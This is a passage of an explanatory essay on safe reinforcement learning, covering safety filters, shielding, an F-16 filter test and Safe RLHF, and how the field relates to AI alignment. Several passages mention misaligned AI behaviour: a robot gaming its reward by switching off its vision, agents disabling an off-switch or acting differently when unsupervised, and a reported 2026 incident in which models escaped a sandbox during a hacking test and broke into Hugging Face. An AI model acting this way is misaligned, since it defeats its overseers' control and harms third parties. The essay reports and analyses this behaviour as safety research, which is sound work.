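Moldovan and Abbeel objected to defining safety in terms of individual states. An action with a small risk may be acceptable once but disastrous if the agent repeats it forever, so they thought only whole policies could be safe. Fisac and colleagues avoid this problem with a stricter safe set, in which some control must keep the system inside the set under every disturbance within an assumed range. Risk then doesn't accumulate, as long as the real disturbances stay within that range.

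### When to override the learner

A safety filter allows any action that keeps the system inside the safe set and overrides any that would take it outside. Suppose the car is 25 m from the wall, driving toward it at 10 m/s, and a filter checks the learner's proposed action once a second.

| Proposal for the next second | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 14 m | 14.4 m | Refuse |
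| Coast | 15 m | 10 m | Allow |

The filter needs the model and the proposed action, but no information about how the learner chose that action, so an engineer can use the same filter with a neural network, a simple controller or a human driver. Current methods differ mainly in how they find the safe set and how abruptly they intervene.

*Reachability analysis*, which Fisac and colleagues use, treats safety as a game between a controller that tries to avoid failure and an opponent that chooses the worst disturbances within the assumed range. The value V of a state is the smallest margin from failure that the system will ever have if both sides play perfectly. The learner keeps control while V is positive. When V reaches zero, the filter applies the action that does most to raise V in the worst case. For the car with known brakes, V equals h, because full braking would leave the car h metres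 from the wall. The filter restricts the learner as little as possible, but computing V usually means solving a differential equation over a grid of states, and the grid becomes too large to compute as the number of state variables grows.

A *control barrier function* is a function such as h that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. In its simplest form, the filter accepts only actions that satisfy

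dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. For the car, dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b), where a is the acceleration, so the condition becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 0.8 per second, the car at 25 m may accelerate at no more than 1 m/s². The filter reduces a request for 2 m/s² to 1 m/s² and does not change a request to coast. If the car is still travelling at 10 m/s at 15 m, h has fallen to 5 and the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more. At the boundary, it must brake at the full 5 m/s². In practice, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at every moment to find the permitted action closest to the learner's.

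Finding a suitable h is the difficult part. The distance x would not work for the car because its rate of change depends on the speed and not directly on the acceleration, so the filter could not use the inequality to determine how hard to brake. Limits on the brakes, engines or motors make a suitable h even harder to find.

*Shielding* comes from computer science and suits problems with a finite number of states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the designer states the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "the car never touches the wall", and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm works out which actions could lead to a violation, and the shield blocks them. For the car, the shield would be a table of rounded distances and speeds, where the entry for 25 m and 10 m/s permits coasting but not accelerating at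 2 m/s². In all the paper's experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. The main drawback is that someone has to provide the model.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes much of that work for a set of simple grid worlds. In one, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and in another it must escape an opponent. A single command translates the environment into a model, from which the software computes the shield once, before training. The designer sets a threshold for how strict the shield should be. In the second world, the shield assumes an adversarial opponent, so the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning to avoid capture by trial and error. The one-command translation is possible because the environment is itself a computer program, so it would not work for a real road.

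Another option is to learn the model during exploration. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) combines a statistical model with model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. For each plan, the method computes a range of possible trajectories, all of which must respect the constraints and end in a set of states already known to be safe. If the next planning attempt fails, the system can still follow the rest of the old plan. The safety guarantee holds with high probability if the model's error margins are reliable.

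### When the model is wrong

Suppose the filter has allowed the car to coast, and the road turns out to be wet. The brakes now slow the car at only 3 m/s². It is 15 m from the wall and needs 16.7 m to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 3 m/s even if it brakes at once. A second earlier, it had 25 m and could still have stopped. The filter calculated correctly but used the wrong value of b, and its guarantee holds only if the model is accurate.

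If an engineer assumed wet roads everywhere, the filter would be safe in both conditions, but on a dry road it would prevent the car from coasting even when there was plenty of room. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between risk and conservativeness. They tried to reduce it by estimating the size of the model's errors during flight and intervening early when the estimates looked unreliable.

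They tested the approach on quadrotors, small drones with four rotors, in a room with a 2.8 m ceiling. The model had only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. In the first test, they started the RL policy in mid-air with all its weights at zero, and the drone immediately fell. Near the floor, the filter commanded full thrust and stopped its fall. After about 40 seconds, the learner climbed on its own, and after 60 it was roughly following a path that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m above the floor. The drone never crashed, but the interventions slowed learning because data collected while the filter was in control contained little information about the learner's own commands.

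In the second test, the drone began with a cautious allowance of 1.5 m/s² in either direction for unmodelled forces. After 10 seconds of flight, the software replaced this with an estimate from the data that was too optimistic, so the new safe set was too large. The drone then measured forces close to the edge of the predicted range, which triggered the safety controller. The controller kept the drone away from the ground until a second estimate, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a more reasonable safe set.

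In the third test, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor about 45 seconds into the flight. The model did not include the fan. With the ordinary filter, the drone struck the ground repeatedly. With the extra check on the model's reliability, the drone detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

This is encouraging, but the fan was a fairly convenient hazard because its effect grew as the drone descended, which let the drone measure the problem before it was too late. A coasting car can measure little about its grip until it brakes. The flights also used the faster version of the reliability check, which guarantees safety only locally.

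A more recent experiment used a much larger aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of a filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. A human pilot flew the jet, not an RL agent, and deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter continually simulated a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and computed the smallest safety margin h along the simulated path. It then blended the two sets of commands:

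command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = exp(−β max(0, h)).

λ is nearly zero far from the limits, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the boundary, where the backup takes over completely. This rule takes little computation for a complicated aircraft because it avoids the derivative of h, but it can alter commands that were already safe. If the car used the same rule with full braking as its backup and β = 0.1 per metre, a request to coast at 25 m would become gentle braking at about 1.1 m/s².

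The jet completed all 14 test points over five flights. It stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against each, and the pilot always kept some control. But the filter became active rather far from the floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing with a more forceful filter, but they preferred to leave the pilot more authority.

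The filter was less exact with g-forces, which it was supposed to keep between 0.2 and 4 g. It kept the commanded force within those limits, but the measured force overshot them by fractions of a g because the jet's actuators behave less simply than the lag used to model them. Singletary and colleagues count these tests as successes, which seems fair for such small overshoots, although the jet did briefly leave the set the filter was meant to keep it in. They suggest using a more detailed actuator model or adding a safety margin to the commanded force.

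## How safe reinforcement learning met and parted from AI alignment

The F-16's filter enforced a floor and a ceiling that engineers had chosen in advance. Safe RL methods usually also need a description of harm, such as a set of error states, a cost function or a safe set. Alignment research studies how to make an AI system behave as its designers or users intend, and much of it is about what happens when that description is wrong or incomplete.

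### Five problems and a dividing line

The two fields met in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). It set out five research problems about accidents, meaning cases where a system did something harmful and unexpected instead of what its designer had in mind. Its running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | How the robot might fail | Source of the failure |
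|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is faster | Wrong objective |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its vision so that it sees no mess | Wrong objective |
| Scalable oversight | Throws out someone's phone because it cannot ask about every item | Objective too expensive to check often |
| Safe exploration | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Right objective, poor knowledge |
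| Distributional shift | Uses office cleaning methods on a factory floor | Right objective, poor knowledge |

Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the five problems and referred readers to García and Fernández's 2015 survey for the details. They mainly added a concern about scale. Engineers can anticipate that a helicopter might hit the ground and program it to climb whenever it gets too low, but a power grid can fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

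The last column of the table marks where safe RL and alignment part. Suppose the robot had unlimited data and learned perfectly from it. It would know what happens when a wet mop meets an outlet, and it would keep the mop away. It would also know exactly what happens to the vase, and it would still knock it over, because its objective gives the vase no value. Better learning therefore cures the mop problem and does nothing for the vase. It may even make reward hacking worse, since a more capable robot can find more ways to cheat. (Unlimited data is not a practical answer to the mop problem either, because collecting the data is the dangerous part.)

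The distinction is less sharp than it appears in the table. Putting the mop in the outlet is a mistake under the robot's objective only if that objective counts the damage. If the designer rewarded clean floors and forgot about electrical fires, the same action would be a side effect. Safe RL researchers normally remove this ambiguity by specifying the harm at the start.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the distinction into a formal test. It introduced small grid environments, each with two scoring rules. The agent sees a reward function R, while a hidden performance function R* measures what the designers want. An environment poses a *robustness* problem if R and R* are the same and a *specification* problem if they differ.

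In one specification problem, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A box stands in the way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where the agent can never move it back. The hidden function R* subtracts 10 points if the box ends up there. If a more careful route takes two extra steps, an agent that follows it scores 2 points lower on the observed reward R but 8 points higher on R*. More training won't teach the agent to take the careful route, because it never observes the penalty.

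The other specification problems concern an agent that can disable its off-switch, one that behaves differently when its supervisor is away, and one that can exploit errors in its reward function. Safe exploration is in the robustness group, along with distributional shift, adversaries and self-modification. Leike and colleagues tested two standard deep RL algorithms, which learned to collect the visible reward quite well after some tuning but scored poorly on the hidden functions. They found this unsurprising because neither algorithm could discover the missing part of the objective.

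An engineer could easily fix the box environment with a constrained MDP by assigning a cost whenever the box is in a corner. But that only works if somebody has anticipated the problem with the box. Leike and colleagues considered writing out every such constraint laborious and brittle, and wanted agents with a general tendency to avoid side effects.

### Does a constraint only move the problem?

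This is the basis of the main alignment objection to constrained RL, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A constrained agent needs a cost function as well as a reward function.
2. People make mistakes when they write cost functions, just as they do when they write reward functions. They may leave out a hazard, or accidentally encourage something harmful.
3. Constrained RL therefore moves the alignment problem to a new place without solving it.

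Ray and colleagues raised this objection themselves in their 2019 paper on Safety Gym and did not dispute its first two steps. They replied that constraints are compatible with learning from people, since researchers were already training reward functions on human judgments and could produce cost functions with the same techniques. They also conjectured that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s would make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a cost function that penalizes hitting people applies whatever the robot is building, even though a reward function for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another.

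The objection seems right about omissions. If a delivery robot's cost function counts collisions but not blocked wheelchair ramps, the robot will block ramps whenever that saves time. The objection seems too strong about weights, because a designer who sets a limit on collisions doesn't have to guess the right penalty for them, though other sources of error remain. Moving the problem can also make it smaller, since it is probably easier to say what a robot must not hit than to write a single reward function that balances collisions against everything else.

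The argument that cost functions transfer between tasks is plausible for a rule against hitting people, but less so for rules that depend on context. A cost function that forbids touching people would suit a warehouse robot but make a nursing robot useless. Safety Gym could not settle whether such rules transfer, because its environments came with predefined cost functions.

### Safe RLHF

Language models provided a better test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. RL then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

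*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, C, whose score is positive for responses it classifies as harmful and negative for those it classifies as harmless.

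The goal was to maximise the average reward subject to

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y.

Dai and colleagues found this difficult to guarantee with RL and replaced it with a limit on the average,

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where raising d makes the limit stricter. They then used the Lagrangian method, adjusting the price of harm as training went on. The weaker limit allows harmless responses to pay for harmful ones. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10 have an average cost of −0.8, so they satisfy the limit with d = 0. The cost model's score also has a meaning as a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−C)), under which it is almost certain that the tenth response is harmful.

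Researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, and put it through three rounds of training. From the second round, they also attacked the model with prompts designed to expose its weaknesses, and added the successful ones to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In ratings based on human comparisons, using the Elo system from chess, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

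Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one quality but worsened the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable penalty. This agrees with what Achiam and colleagues found with simulated robots in 2017.

The experiment gives the 2019 reply some support. People can supply a cost function through their judgments, and asking about helpfulness and safety separately made those judgments somewhat more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the overall preferences, it became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF.

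Errors are still possible. People chose the 14 categories, and a harm outside them has no cost. The cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of test responses as safe or unsafe. The first round's cost model had scored 95.6% on its own test data, while those of the later rounds scored about 85%, probably because the attack prompts were harder to judge. The experiment provides little evidence about transfer to new tasks, since it covered only single-turn conversations and used the same 14 categories throughout.

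### Constrained methods in 2025 and 2026

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, found much worse results for Safe RLHF when they started from newer models that already refused most harmful requests. The table gives their results for Llama3-8B-Instruct, including those for their own method, NSPO. The first three rows show how often the model gave harmful answers to test prompts, and the last two show its accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics.

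| Test | Original model | After Safe RLHF | After NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 1.36% | 14.39% | 0.06% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 7.50% | 41.34% | 0.18% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful) | 2.00% | 16.33% | 1.33% |
| MMLU (correct) | 63.79% | 58.91% | 63.64% |
| GSM8K (correct) | 75.44% | 51.71% | 76.42% |

On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Safe RLHF made five of the seven safety scores worse and two better. Niu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so these results call for some caution. A plausible explanation is that the helpfulness data seem to reward compliance with harmful requests. When Niu and colleagues trained Llama3 on the helpfulness preferences alone, using a different algorithm, its HarmBench rate rose to 57%. If a model is already within its cost limit, the Lagrangian method does little to counteract this effect until the average cost gets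 too high.

NSPO reverses the roles of the two goals. It makes safety the objective and treats general ability as the thing to protect. Let W be a matrix of weights in the model and K the internal activations that a sample of ordinary prompts produces. NSPO restricts each weight update Δ to directions for which ΔK = 0, so that

(W + Δ)K = WK,

and this part of the model responds to those prompts as it did before. In practice the restriction is approximate, and it covers only abilities that the sample represents. (Niu and colleagues used 1,000 prompts on common sense, mathematics and code.) The word "constrained" thus refers here to the permitted changes in the weights, and there is no cost limit. The definition of harm comes from another AI model, Llama Guard, which scores the responses, so the relocation objection applies to NSPO as well.

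Other researchers have kept the cost limit but changed its form. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor to Safe RLHF that requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the language model generates text, without changing the model's weights. Researchers also want to reduce the computation needed. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has to train three models, which takes a lot of memory and computing power.

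The Lagrangian method has also returned to robotics. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses it to train robot models that take in images and instructions and produce movements. Practice runs take place in a learned simulation of the world, so mistakes damage nothing. Alignment researchers have borrowed from the control side too. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, recommend shielding and similar designs because they doubt that training can guarantee good behaviour when nobody is checking.

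### What counts as safe exploration?

Safe RLHF used the constraints from safe RL but mostly omitted safe exploration. Harmful text that a language model writes during training usually reaches only a scoring model or a paid crowdworker, while a helicopter that explores badly crashes. Soon after OpenAI released Safety Gym, Alex Ray, one of its creators, discussed with the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah what safe exploration should mean for more capable systems.

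Shah said that safety in machine learning usually means that the agent makes no harmful mistakes. He did not think this definition made sense for very powerful systems. It does make sense for a self-driving car that must learn without ever crashing, because engineers can use what they already know to guide the training.

Hubinger thought "accident" was too vague. It could mean any failure the engineer didn't intend, which would include most of AI safety. It could also mean the agent's failure to get what it was trying to get, but preventing those failures just makes the agent more capable. He preferred to distinguish two kinds of exploration. An agent may explore during an episode because the information will help it before the episode ends. The training algorithm may also make it try things that only help in later episodes, often reducing its reward in the current one. He proposed that safe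 exploration should mean improving this second kind.

His deeper concern was that better exploration could make an agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained in mazes where a green arrow always marked the exit might learn to look for the arrow instead of the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it may explore efficiently, but only to find the arrow. It has no reason to investigate whether the arrow was what its designers wanted.

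Shah replied that this was a different problem and should not have the same name. He also doubted that an agent's own goals would affect exploration across episodes, since in ordinary deep RL a human-designed algorithm controls that exploration. He thought Safety Gym already measured exploration across episodes, judged by the designers' objective, because it counts violations throughout training.

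Ray was less attached to the definitions. He expected the boundaries between episodes to disappear eventually, because people learn well without them, and the two kinds of exploration would then merge. He also doubted that accidents form a distinct category. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but engineers would also like it to avoid movements that slowly wear out its joints. He repeated a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times, and he thought the most useful thing for now was to learn from fewer mistakes.

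Shah's account fits the existing literature best. From Schneider's production line to the Mars rover, researchers were trying to prevent damage they could already describe, and none of them were worried about the agent's goals. Hubinger's maze involves exploration, but it belongs with the specification problems of alignment. Hubinger more or less conceded a related point when he treated constraints as part of the objective, written in a slightly different form. On that view, constrained RL is partly an alignment method, and its success depends on whether the designer has written the right constraints.

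Language models can now also do real damage before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Baum and colleagues cite the incident as an example of agents exploiting a gap in monitoring, not as a failure of safe exploration.

### Two histories of "AI safety"

The history of "AI safety" is commonly told in two ways, and safe RL is prominent in only one of them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that superintelligent AI could pose to human survival. According to the paper, *Concrete Problems* then turned these philosophical concerns into a technical programme.

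Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, place AI safety in the longer tradition of engineering safety. They searched for papers on AI or machine learning that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and selected 383, most of them peer-reviewed. When they mapped which terms occurred together, safe RL formed one of four clusters; the others were the aims of AI safety research, supervised learning and adversarial attacks. Papers in the RL cluster mostly dealt with controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments. Unsafe exploration was the fifth most common of eight types of risk, behind noisy data, lack of monitoring, misspecified systems and lack of control enforcement. The least common type was "undesirable behavior", which included the papers on existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that a very small fraction of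 the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested practical techniques.

The engineering history is clearly right about the methods. Researchers were studying unsafe exploration by 1993, and *Concrete Problems* acknowledged a sizeable literature on the subject. The paper mentioned superintelligence mainly to say that one could discuss accidents productively without it. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky also influenced the field. *AI Safety Gridworlds* cited Bostrom among the public figures who had called for more safety research, and Leike and colleagues chose its problems with very powerful future agents in mind. Without concern about such agents, problems such as the off-switch would probably have received much less attention.

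The review's method also favours the engineering history. A search for "safe" and "reinforcement learning" will find control papers whose authors may have had little contact with the alignment community. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out online forums and most preprints, where much alignment research appears, and that their search ended in November 2023. Their follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), added 1,397 papers, largely from AI companies and safety organisations, so the original 383 made up only 22% of the new collection. This time, they described AI safety as mainly concerned with anticipating risks from AI capabilities.
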